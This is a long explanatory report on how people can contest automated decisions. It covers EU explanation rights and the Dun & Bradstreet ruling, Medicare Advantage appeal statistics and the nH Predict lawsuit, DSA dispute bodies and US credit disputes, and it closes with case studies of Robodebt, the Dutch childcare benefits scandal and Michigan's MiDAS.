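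The duty to disclose which data the agency used helps Maria more than the counterfactual does. The agency could truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan with €2,000 less card debt. But it would also have to tell her that it used an unpaid phone bill, and she would know at once that the bill wasn't hers. The Court said the explanation should let people check that their data are correct and use their rights to state their view and contest the decision.

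Dun & Bradstreet could not keep its method from the customer merely by calling it a trade secret. A company that believes an explanation would reveal secrets, or other people's data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court also held that EU law does not allow a national rule that generally denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

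Metikoš (2025), in *Dun & Bradstreet*, calls the ruling a pyrrhic victory for people who want to contest AI decisions. He objects that the Court excluded in-depth technical information from disclosure and introduced a burdensome procedure for weighing interests. The exclusion matters little to Maria, who needs one line of her credit record, but far more to someone who suspects the model itself is faulty, because evidence of disagreement between models is technical. Freiesleben and colleagues think the right to an explanation arguably covers such evidence and what-if access, but the Court did not say so. *Going beyond computer says no* (2026) notes that the Court left open what counts as "meaningful" information.

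The procedure is also slow. The Court gave its answer more than five years after the Austrian decision of 2019, in a dispute over a contract worth €10 a month. Few customers would pursue a case that long for their own benefit, though many others can now rely on the result.

### The Dutch draft guidance on explanations

The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) tried to turn these duties into practical instructions in a 31-page draft. It consulted on the draft from 21 April to 26 May 2026 and planned to publish a final version later that year, according to *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*.

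Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) summarises the two kinds of explanation in the draft. Organisations should always offer a general explanation, usually before the decision, of what kinds of data the system may use and how much they count. People can also request a specific explanation, which covers the data used in their case, the weight of each factor, intermediate results such as scores, and how the data led to the decision.

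PPC Land reports that organisations normally have a month to respond to such a request, and up to two more if it is complex. Maria could therefore wait three months to learn about the phone bill. The bank could avoid the delay by naming the bill in its refusal e-mail.

The authority wants organisations to write plainly. Citing an Amsterdam court judgment, it advises against words such as "may" and "possibly". Its bad example is a message telling an applicant that they "scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1". The better version explains that the amount requested had the most influence on the refusal. This is clearer, but an e-mail that gave Maria only "credit history" as the reason would be just as plain and no more useful to her.

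The draft accepts factor weights and counterfactuals as possible explanations, but says organisations may have to add to them. It cites a study which found that none of the available techniques explains a decision completely enough for the person to check it. This fits the argument of Freiesleben and colleagues, though the authority reached its view by starting from the law.

The authority's position on opaque models, such as large neural networks, could have greater consequences. It sees no technique that explains these models' decisions well enough, and tells organisations to work out whether they can meet their duties before using such a model. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026) concludes that organisations using these models for fully automated decisions are unlikely to comply. Asking a language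 model to explain its answer doesn't count as an explanation either. For example, a model that says the square root of 9 is 3 because 3 times 3 is 9 has justified the answer without describing how it was produced.

An organisation may shorten an explanation to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming the system, but it needs a concrete reason. It must still explain as much as it can, tell the person that it has left something out and why, and mention their right to complain to the authority or go to court.

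Like Article 22, these duties do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. Maria would then have only her ordinary right to see her data and perhaps a right under Article 86 of the AI Act.

### Letting applicants test the system

With a counterfactual explanation, the lender chooses which changes to tell the applicant about. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes that the applicant choose instead. People could ask for access within 30 days of an adverse decision and submit up to 50 altered versions of their own data to the model version used in their decision. They would see the resulting scores but not the model's inner workings.

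In Stewart's example, a hiring system gives a 58-year-old applicant a score of 0.42, below the 0.60 she needs. She changes only her graduation year, from 1991 to 2011, and gets 0.71. Crossing the threshold this way would be grounds for an appeal. So would a shift of more than 15 percentile points, a shift of more than 5 points for somebody close to the threshold, or at least three changes that together fit a known pattern of discrimination. The employer would have to justify the difference, but the decision would not change automatically.

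That restraint avoids the problem in the German loan example, because a strange result leads to a review rather than directly to a reversal. Maria would need only one query, setting the number of unpaid bills to zero. She would see 630 and attach the result to her letter. But she would first have to know that the agency had a bill on file, so the test is useful only together with the data.

Lenders will object that applicants could copy the model or learn to game it. Stewart replies that 50 queries are too few to reconstruct a system with many inputs. Simple scores are easier to copy. Anyone who knew that Maria's score was a weighted sum of three features could work out the formula from her own score and three well-chosen queries. Lenders could also cheat by making the test version behave better than the real one, as some carmakers did in emissions tests. Stewart suggests unannounced tests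 by regulators and penalties for lenders that treat test queries differently.

Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions in 19 countries to show that access to evidence matters. In the 120 disputes that had ended, the people affected succeeded in 101 of the 109 cases where they had obtained at least some evidence about the system, but in only 1 of the 11 where they had none. Among those with evidence, the quality of the organisation's explanation made almost no difference. The four people who had received detailed explanations but had no evidence all lost.

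These figures can't show that access helps claimants win, as Stewart acknowledges. Lawyers turn down claims they can't prove, and judges are more likely to order disclosure when a claim is strong. The coding adds to the problem because Stewart, who coded all the cases alone, counted a borderline case as having partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable claims about the system, which people with good cases are more likely to be able to do. Only 11 finished cases lacked access. Six claims against online platforms failed because of a legal immunity, even though the claimants had full access.

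The testing portal is still a design, and Freiesleben and colleagues tried out their ideas on loan records, not applicants. The interviews by Yurrita and colleagues come closer to real use, and the hosts they interviewed struggled with even a short list of factors. Some people would probably need an adviser's help to make sense of 50 test results, or even to decide what to test.

### What the records must contain

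Whoever reviews Maria's appeal also needs evidence, possibly months after the refusal. Suppose the bank's log shows only that the software retrieved a credit record at 09:14:02, received a score of 540 at 09:14:03 and sent a refusal at 09:14:04. Even if the log is complete and protected from tampering, the reviewer can't tell from it whether somebody else's bill caused the refusal.

According to *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026), the missing information is what kind of thing each event involved in legal terms, and how the events were related. A record must identify both to establish a fact about particular events. For Maria's appeal, the log would have to show that the agency had used a debt record with a certain name, date of birth and address, and that this record was used to calculate her score. To rerun the score without the bill, the reviewer would also need the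 data, model version and cut-off used that morning.

Janssen works through four such questions, mostly about AI agents: whether protected data left a controlled environment, whether information crossed an internal barrier, whether an agent had valid authority when it acted, and whether a person could have intervened. An ordinary log can't answer the last question because it records what the software did, but not who had the power to stop it or how long they had. If the bank's log showed that a loan officer first opened Maria's file at 09:20, the officer could not have prevented a refusal sent at 09:14. A regulator could use such records to check a bank's claim that its staff are meaningfully involved.

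Article 12 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically. Janssen notes that the article, as worded, does not require them to classify or connect those events. A bank could therefore comply and still be unable to reconstruct why it refused someone.

Even better records can be false or incomplete, and they won't contain anything that happened outside the software, such as a phone call between two employees. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) includes traceability in its score for how contestable a system is, with points for features such as how detailed the records are and how long the organisation keeps them. But the organisation fills in the scoring questionnaire itself, and a bank could earn those points without ever having used its logs to correct a decision.

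Janssen plans to test the theory by giving three panels of experts the same cases. One panel will get a plain log, another a log that shows how events are connected, and the third a log that also classifies the events in legal terms. If the panel with the plain log answers the questions about connected events as well as the third panel, Janssen will accept that the theory is wrong or trivial. The July 2026 report describes the plan but has no results.

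## Records of appeals: who complains, who wins and what it costs

In 2024, American insurers refused 4.1 million requests for medical care under Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the public health insurance that mainly covers people over 65. Patients or their doctors appealed about one refusal in nine, and the insurers reversed about four in five of those, wholly or in part. Roughly 380,000 appeals at least partly succeeded, while nobody challenged more than 3.6 million of the refusals.

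### Refusals of care in Medicare Advantage

Prior authorization means that a doctor must get the insurer's approval before treating the patient. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the US health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers decided 52.8 million such requests in 2024 and refused 7.7 per cent. People appealed 11.5 per cent of the refusals, up from 7.5 per cent in 2019, and 80.7 per cent of the appeals succeeded.

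Insurers use AI to review some requests, but not all, and they don't have to report which ones. These figures therefore don't show how many refusals involved AI. A bill in Congress would require insurers to report how many requests they approved or refused with the help of such technology.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports a lower success rate for 2025, 67 per cent. The fall may not be real, because the newer figure covers non-urgent requests at six large insurers and KFF weighted it by the number of members instead of appeals.

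The rates also vary widely with the kind of care. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general, covers requests to 19 insurers in June 2024 for places in skilled nursing facilities, where people recover after a hospital stay. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) compares those results with the inspector general's results for two more intensive kinds of care.

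| Requests | Refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| – skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% |
| – inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| – long-term care hospitals | 65% | 36% | 36% |
| Traditional Medicare, selected services, 2022 | 27.6% | 6.4% | 28.7% |

Among the three kinds of care after a hospital stay, people won less often where they appealed more often. Economists would expect this if higher appeal rates brought in more weak cases. That can't explain the whole table, because traditional Medicare, the government's own scheme, had both the lowest appeal rate and the lowest success rate. The coverage rules and the patients also differ.

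Even patients who win an appeal lose time waiting for the decision. *New Government Reports Show High Denial and Overturn Rates*, by the nursing home trade association AHCA/NCAL, cites the inspector general's finding that people who appealed a skilled nursing refusal waited six days on average, and 17 per cent waited ten days or more. Meanwhile, patients stay in hospital, where many owe a daily charge, and their rehabilitation is on hold.

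### Why insurers reverse their own refusals

When an insurer reverses 95 per cent of the refusals people appeal, it may have been wrong in nearly all of those cases, or, as KFF points out, the first requests may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied with the appeal. Refusing a request with a missing document was reasonable on the evidence the insurer had, although a phone call might have avoided the refusal.

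A third possibility is that insurers reverse their refusals for tactical reasons. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a refusal on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, whose ruling binds the insurer. Losing at that stage also counts against the insurer in the government's star ratings. Reversing the few refusals that people appeal may therefore be cheaper than defending them.

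A rough calculation shows how an insurer could save money by refusing care even if it loses 95 per cent of appeals. Traditional Medicare spent an average of $16,000 on a stay in a skilled nursing facility in 2023. Out of 100 refusals, people appeal 18 and win 17, which leaves 83 in place. The insurer therefore avoids up to $1.3 million in nursing costs, minus whatever it spends on other care for the same patients. Some of the 83 refusals are presumably correct, and the figures don't prove that insurers reason this way.

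The inspector general has suggested that automatic outside review gives insurers a reason to consider first-level appeals more carefully. This would help explain why success rates in 2025 were lower in two other markets where outside review isn't automatic. The rate was 47 per cent in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43 per cent in the federal marketplace for individual insurance. UnitedHealth is an exception, since it reversed 81 per cent of appealed refusals in Medicaid even though outside review isn't automatic there.

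The insurers' association, AHIP, disputes the inspector general's reports. According to Connole, AHIP says the reports don't account for wide variations in the cost and quality of care after a hospital stay. That is a fair argument for checking requests, but it doesn't explain why insurers reversed almost every appealed refusal of skilled nursing care.

The contractor naviHealth, which UnitedHealth owns, processed half of the skilled nursing requests in the inspector general's study. It refused 14 per cent, compared with 11 per cent when insurers processed requests themselves, and insurers reversed 97 per cent of its refusals that were appealed. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 per cent, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. Because appeals nearly always succeeded, whether a refusal was reversed depended mostly on whether the patient appealed, rather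 than on the strength of their case.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The best-known lawsuit over software and refused care also concerns NaviHealth. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (Potter, 2026), a newsletter article by a critic of the industry.

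NaviHealth's tool, nH Predict, compares a patient with about six million others in a database and estimates how much care the patient will need. Lokken's estate and other customers sued in November 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' judgment and threatened to dismiss employees who did not follow them. Potter adds that internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length. If staff worked under such a target, they had very little power in practice to override the software.

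The company denies that the tool decides coverage. A spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* calls it a guide to the help a patient may need and says coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms.

In February 2025, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed five of the seven claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let two claims about the insurance contract go ahead. UnitedHealth told customers in its documents that its clinical staff and physicians make coverage decisions, and the remaining claims depend on whether it kept that promise. The plaintiffs could therefore win without the court determining how often nH Predict was wrong.

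In the same ruling, the judge excused the plaintiffs from finishing the appeal process. Medicare patients must normally complete all four levels of appeal before they can sue: an independent review organisation, a second review by the same organisation, an administrative law judge, and the Medicare Appeals Council. None of the plaintiffs had done so. They alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new refusal whenever a patient won, and that it paid the few claims that neared the end of the process, so that nobody ever obtained a final decision. At that stage of the lawsuit, the judge had to assume that the allegations were true, and he did not decide whether they were.

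If they are true, even a binding decision does little for the patient. Someone who wins an appeal has to start again when the next refusal arrives a few days later, and an ill person will probably give up before the insurer does.

The court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) requires UnitedHealth to disclose how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, and how the company's AI review board oversaw it. UnitedHealth may withhold the source code, data and rules. The magistrate judge did not decide whether the tool makes coverage decisions, which is the main factual dispute.

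*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected customers. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, four years after it began. In August 2026, UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which can prevent customers from challenging prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs argue that the request came far too late (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). They want damages partly for premiums they say were too high for a service that replaced doctors with software.

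### The refusals that nobody appeals

The claim that nH Predict has a "90 per cent error rate" also comes from the complaint. Potter explains that the figure is the alleged share of challenged refusals that were reversed, and that only about 0.2 per cent of patients ever appealed, according to the lawsuit. The inspector general's finding that people appealed 18 per cent of refusals does not contradict this, because it concerns admission to a nursing facility and is a share of refusals, not of patients. Neither reversal rate measures how often the software is wrong.

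In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 80.7 per cent of the refusals that people appealed, but this rate does not show what share of all refusals were wrong. On average, people appealed 115 of every 1,000 refusals, and insurers reversed 93. If every appeal was decided correctly, that share could be anywhere from 9.3 per cent, if the 885 refusals that nobody appealed were all correct, to 97.8 per cent, if they were all wrong.

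Only a sample that includes people who did not appeal can narrow this down. The HHS inspector general took such a sample for an earlier audit, in which experts examined 250 refusals chosen at random from a single week in June 2019. The American Hospital Association's *OIG Medicare Advantage coverage denials raise health care access concerns* (2022) reports that 13 per cent of the refusals were for care that met Medicare's coverage rules.

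In the same year, people appealed 7.5 per cent of refusals, and a little over 80 per cent of appeals succeeded. For every 1,000 refusals, that is 75 appeals and about 60 reversals, while the audit implies 130 wrong refusals. Even if all 60 reversals corrected the kind of mistake the auditors were looking for, another 70 mistakes were among the 925 refusals that nobody appealed, so appeals repaired less than half of the errors. If some reversals resulted from new documents instead, appeals repaired even fewer.

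The audit covered 15 large insurers and one week, so these numbers are rough. About four-fifths of the appealed refusals were overturned, but only about one in eight of all refusals broke the rules. People with good cases seem to have appealed much more often than others, as Shavell's theory predicts, though most people with good cases may still not have appealed.

The inspector general found that insurers refused 40 per cent of requests for skilled nursing care from people already living in nursing homes, compared with 11 per cent of requests from everybody else. Many nursing home residents would find it hard to appeal alone. The government expects to require more detailed reporting from 2027. This should show which services account for the most refusals, though KFF expects the data to take several years to appear.

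### Removed posts and blocked accounts in the EU

Online platforms remove far more posts than any insurer refuses treatments, and an outside review can cost more than the post is worth to anyone but its author. The EU's Digital Services Act still gives users several ways to challenge a platform's decision. A platform that removes a post or suspends an account must tell the user why and how to challenge it. The user can complain to the platform for free, and Article 20 forbids the platform to decide complaints by automated means alone. Users can also go to court or, under Article 21, to a certified outside body.

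These bodies have begun to publish figures. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues reviewed the reports of five of the nine bodies that EU countries had certified by June 2026. The reviewers work for one of the bodies, User Rights in Berlin, and for Tremau, which sells moderation software and advice, so they have an interest in the system's success. Platforms pay for the procedures, and users pay nothing except a small fee in Hungary. A case may take up to 90 days. Platforms must engage with the bodies in good faith but need not follow their decisions.

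Many complaints never get a hearing. User Rights received 8,749 cases and declared 4,281 inadmissible, about half of those because they fell outside Article 21. The Hungarian body turned away people whose accounts were suspended after being hacked, saying there was no separate decision to challenge.

Users who get a hearing usually win. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 per cent of the cases it concluded, but it did not always review the content itself. In disputes over restricted content where the platform should have supplied the material, 66 per cent of decisions rested on missing information, and almost all of these went to the user. When User Rights could carry out a substantive legal review, it rejected the platform's assessment in 72.1 per cent of cases.

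The difference is larger at another body, ACE. It made more than 7,000 "default decisions" because it could not see the content. In the 3,000 or so cases where it could, it sided with the user 59 per cent of the time. If all the defaults counted as wins for users, the overall rate would be about 88 per cent. Default decisions are justified because a platform could otherwise block any review by withholding the post. But the 59 per cent is a better guide to how often moderators make mistakes, although it covers only people who complained.

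People who win an appeal do not always get what they wanted. User Rights measured how often the platform restored the complainant's post or removed the one they had reported. This happened in 69 per cent of cases on TikTok, 53 per cent on LinkedIn and fewer than 7 per cent on the platforms of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. A Facebook user could easily wait three months for a favourable decision and still not get the post back.

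Some of the most useful corrections came before any ruling, when the outside body sent the user's explanation to the platform and the platform reversed its decision. This settled 35.8 per cent of the cases that User Rights completed, though the share was above half for one platform and about 2 per cent for another. At a smaller body, CEAH, it settled only 16 of 165 cases. As with the insurers, a platform may give way because it sees the mistake or because arguing would cost more.

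Eder and colleagues hope that platforms will also use the decisions to retrain moderators and adjust their automated systems, which could help people who never complain. A default decision can't be used this way because it contains no finding about the post.

### Disputes over US credit reports

An American in Maria Keller's position would dispute the phone bill with a credit bureau. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the bureau must investigate for free, normally within 30 days, and correct or delete anything it cannot verify. The three national bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, receive millions of disputes a year and were processing them in bulk long before language models existed.

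Credit bureaus use a shared system called e-OSCAR to pass consumers' disputes to the companies that reported the debts. The bureau reduces each complaint to a short code, such as one meaning that the account is not the consumer's. The company checks its own records and replies with another code. In 2012, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, reported that the credit bureaus passed on about 85 per cent of disputed items this way.

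That is quick and cheap, and it works well enough if a company has recorded a payment twice, but much less well in cases of mistaken identity. The phone company's records do show that a Maria Keller owes money, so unless somebody compares the dates of birth and addresses, the company will confirm the debt and the bureau will tell Maria that it has investigated.

In a study the US Federal Trade Commission published in 2012, 1,001 consumers reviewed their credit reports with expert help, whether or not they had ever complained. About a quarter found something that might affect their credit and disputed it. Roughly four in five of those who did got a change to at least one report, and about one in twenty of all participants moved into a better risk category. The figures are old, but the design is better than anything available for Medicare Advantage or social media because it includes people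 who were harmed but never complained.

| Route | Success among people who used it | Who pays | Time | What the decision binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage appeal | 80.7% in 2024 | The insurer runs the first review; patients bear the delay | Six days on average for skilled nursing | The insurer must follow an independent reviewer's reversal |
| Article 21 dispute at User Rights | 84.4% of concluded cases | The platform | Up to 90 days | Nothing |
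| US credit report dispute | About four in five in the 2012 study | The bureau and the company that reported the debt | Normally 30 days | The entry, but not the lender's earlier refusal |

All three success rates are close to 80 per cent, but the systems differ much more than the rates do, and each rate can overstate the number of mistakes for a different reason. Insurers may give in to avoid an outside review, platforms may lose because they failed to send the post, and a credit bureau must delete a true entry if the lender doesn't answer in time.

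### Appeals written by AI, and AI that judges them

Writing a decent appeal against an insurer used to take an evening, or an hour of a doctor's unpaid time. A language model can draft one in a minute, and free services such as Fight Health Insurance do so from the refusal letter. The official statistics on Medicare Advantage don't record how appeals were written, so they can't show whether these letters do better than others. About 80 per cent of Medicare Advantage appeals succeed, so a service that advertised that success rate would only be matching the average.

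Their effect on the number of appeals is easier to work out. The 1,000 refusals from 2019 led to 75 appeals and 60 justified reversals, and 70 of the 925 refusals that nobody appealed were also errors. If AI led a random 225 of those 925 people to appeal, about 17 of them would have good cases. A reviewer who never errs would then reverse 77 of 300 refusals, and the success rate would fall from 80 to 26 per cent.

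Seventeen more people get care they were entitled to, though an insurer might well present that fall as proof that AI is flooding it with hopeless appeals. Correcting those errors takes 225 extra reviews, or about 13 for each error, compared with fewer than two in the original appeals. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly reversed 4 per cent of the correct refusals, the extra appeals would add about eight errors while correcting at most 17.

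The success rate would fall much less if AI mostly helped people who knew they had a good case but were put off by the paperwork, rather than a random selection of people. But a letter-writing tool doesn't help people who don't know they can complain, as many in the Dutch survey didn't.

For years, credit repair companies have sent credit bureaus mass-produced dispute letters on behalf of paying customers. The law lets a bureau end an investigation if it reasonably considers the dispute frivolous. This reduces the workload, but a bureau can also dismiss a complaint about a real error because the person chose a poor template. Insurers and platforms that receive a surge of similar letters will be tempted to dismiss them as frivolous too.

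They could also use AI to read the appeals. Software already plays a growing part in first decisions. KFF thinks this is part of the reason insurers now answer half of standard requests within about a day, and the government has been testing it since January 2026 for some requests in traditional Medicare in six states. On appeal, the safest use is probably a version of Shavell's cheap preliminary review. Software could check whether the letter supplies the missing document, approve the request at once if it does, and send everything else to a person. That way it could not turn anyone down, though it might approve too many requests.

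An AI system that can reject appeals is riskier than one that can only grant them, because it will repeat the first mistake if it uses the same records and model. The Digital Services Act bans fully automated decisions on complaints, but that would not prevent this if moderators approved the AI's recommendations without checking them.

Letters that are easy to write also weaken the separation of good cases from bad ones that Shavell described. A weak case can now come with four well-argued pages, so reviewers have less reason to give weight to the argument and more reason to ask for evidence they can check. For Maria, that would be written confirmation from the phone company of the date of birth on the contract.

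## Case reports: how both safeguards failed together

In March 2017, a tribunal in Australia set aside one person's welfare debt, ruling that the government could not prove such a debt by averaging a person's income. The government did not challenge the decision, but it kept using the same method on other people for another 32 months.

### Robodebt

From about July 2015 to November 2019, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Department of Human Services used software to look for people who had received too much in benefits. The software took each person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the period the employer had reported, and compared the result with what the person had declared each fortnight.

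Averaging works for people with a steady wage, but not for students or casual workers. A student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then stop working and claim benefits for the other half, correctly declaring no income. If the employer's report covers the whole year, the software spreads the A$13,000 over 26 fortnights and calculates A$500 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. If benefits fall by 40 cents for every dollar earned, the student appears to owe A$2,600. The department also added a 10 per cent "recovery fee".

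Before Robodebt, the department also matched its data with the tax office's, but compliance officers reviewed the most suspicious files by hand and often asked the person or the employer for more information. Kyrou (2024) explains in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that Robodebt removed this step. In most cases, no official was involved. People had to disprove the alleged debt themselves, and if they didn't reply, the department treated it as real.

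Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 avoided the problem by not mentioning income averaging.

People who disputed a debt could ask the department for an internal review and then go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Between 2016 and 2022, the tribunal's first tier questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 decisions and accepted the method in about 114. But it heard these cases in private and did not publish its decisions. If the department had appealed, the second tier would usually have published the result. In May 2018, an internal recommendation was against appealing because an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

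Terry Carney, who wrote the March 2017 ruling, had invited the department to the hearing and asked it to address particular questions of law. The department did not attend and left two of the questions unanswered. It then continued to reject his reasoning on the grounds that not every tribunal member agreed with him. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews and was the official best placed to apply the ruling to other complaints, later admitted that she had never read it, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

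Beach (2026), the judge who approved the latest settlement, writes in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that the government claimed at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The tribunal's 545 decisions for and against averaging were roughly one for every 800 people with an unlawful debt.

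Courts stopped the scheme, but not at the first attempt. In 2019, Madeleine Masterton sued over her debt, but the department recalculated it as zero, which left the court with nothing to decide. In a second case, brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded in November 2019 that her debt had no lawful basis. The same month, other recipients began a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position.

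### Two settlements, eleven years after the first debts

The government agreed to refund the money it had collected. It also paid about A$112 million to settle the class action, and the Federal Court approved the settlement in June 2021. At that point the claimants did not have the documents that would show what officials had known.

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, obtained those documents. It heard 115 witnesses and received more than 958,000 documents from the government, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Its findings supported a much more serious claim, misfeasance in public office, which requires that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or did not care whether they were. In September 2024, two members of the original class sought to reopen the settlement. The government agreed to a new settlement a year later, and Beach approved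 it on 23 June 2026.

The new settlement adds A$475 million in compensation, up to A$60 million for administration and A$13.5 million for legal costs. A company that funded part of the litigation gets A$35 million of the compensation. People who repaid unlawful debts can choose a fixed A$1,750 without further proof, or have their losses assessed individually. Some others can get A$1,000 if they show the debt harmed them. Close relatives and partners of people who died can also claim if the debt contributed to the death and they developed a psychiatric illness as a result.

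Only people who registered can receive anything. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 claimants, so at most 29 per cent of those with unlawful debts will receive money. In *New robodebt class action settlement*, Services Australia expects fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. It expects the first individually assessed payments in mid-2028, so someone who received a false debt in 2016 could wait twelve years for full compensation.

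Ministers had expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The New Daily reports that the scheme has instead cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Officials were much more involved in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013, the tax authority used a model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, with Dutch nationality as one of the inputs. The highest-scoring files went to an official without an explanation of why the model had selected them. Other parents came under suspicion because they used a childcare agency that investigators distrusted. The investigators stopped payments to the agency's customers as a group, which a different model would not have prevented.

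Once a file was under investigation, a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could cost a family its entire benefit for the year. The authority demanded repayment, often of tens of thousands of euros. If it classed the parent's conduct as intentional or grossly negligent, it also refused a normal payment plan.

In the Netherlands, parents could object and go to court, but until October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law. So even a careful judge would have ruled against many of them. In Australia, by contrast, the tribunal had rejected the rule, but the department ignored its decisions.

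People outside the ordinary appeal process exposed the fault. A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, noticed the same treatment in case after case among families who used one childminding agency in Eindhoven. In August 2017 the national ombudsman published a critical report on those families' cases and recommended compensation. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and several members of parliament kept asking questions, and a parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 called the result an unprecedented injustice. The government resigned in January 2021.

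The tax authority could have acted earlier. In March 2017 its own legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, who is now the state secretary in charge of redress, wrote that it should compensate the Eindhoven parents, but her superiors set the memo aside.

### Repairing 43,753 cases

The Dutch compensation scheme has become a large decision-making system with its own errors and appeals. Parents who apply get a quick first check, with €30,000 if they pass, and then a full assessment. By the end of 2025, the scheme had recognised 43,753 victims and cost about €6.9 billion, according to the government's answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament (*Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2026). Just over €1.7 billion of that was basic compensation. The average award after a full assessment was about €40,400. Families that used every part of the scheme, including debt relief and other support, received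 about €117,500 on average before extra damages, according to another government answer to the Tweede Kamer.

The quick check missed 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later recognised as victims. They make up about a third of everyone the scheme has recognised.

Court deadlines did little to speed up decisions. Courts ordered the compensation agency to decide by a certain date 17,937 times, and it missed the date 14,083 times (79 per cent), after which it often owed the parent a penalty payment. In June 2026, the Council of State concluded that these penalties no longer worked as an incentive. Palmen accepted this in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) and wrote that the system had proved unable to help so many parents in time.

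Parents whose losses exceeded the standard amounts can claim extra damages. More than 20,000 had done so by June 2026, and the ministry expected about 26,000 in total. The original procedure assessed each parent's losses individually, and clearing the queue that way would have taken another ten to twenty years. The government therefore added two faster routes. One is an online desk where parents list their losses and may get an offer after a month. The other is a foundation, SGH, that listens to a parent's story and works out an amount from it.

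Four in five parents chose the foundation, though it takes about three times as long. In September 2026 it was completing around 300 claims a month and needed to complete at least 675, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). Parents may well value being heard more than speed, as research on procedural justice would predict, but the scheme lacked the staff for this. By October, the government looked unable to meet its target of finishing by the end of 2027. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that Palmen estimated each year of delay would cost about €200 million.

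The scheme may also have compensated many people the authority had treated correctly. In June 2026, the newspaper NRC reported, citing seven sources, that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received €30,000 or more. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and that the extra cases delayed help for real victims. If NRC is right, nearly half of the recognised parents did not qualify, and paying them cost at least €600 million.

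Palmen rejects the figure. Much of the dispute is about whether the authority wrote to parents before it stopped their benefits. Its records may show that a standard letter went out, but not whether the parent replied. She says only a complete reassessment of every parent could settle this, and she refuses to put them through one.

An agency that lost or never kept proper records cannot reasonably demand perfect proof from its victims, so it has to accept some false claims to reach the true ones. But when claims wait in a queue, a generous threshold also delays help for the people it is meant to serve, because each additional claimant takes staff time from the others.

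### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The system compared unemployment claims with employers' wage reports. According to people who later sued, it spread a quarter's wages evenly over the weeks, the same mistake Australia made two years later.

When the figures differed, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire with about ten days to reply. If the claimant didn't reply, the system could find them guilty of fraud without any staff member looking at the case. Many of the accused had stopped claiming long before and no longer checked the online account where the questions arrived. The penalty was four times the disputed amount, on top of repayment and interest, and the agency could take it from wages and tax refunds.

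Accused people had 30 days to appeal, but some first heard of the accusation when a tax refund disappeared, often after the deadline had passed. A reminder to appeal in the notice would not have helped them, because the notice was in an account they never opened.

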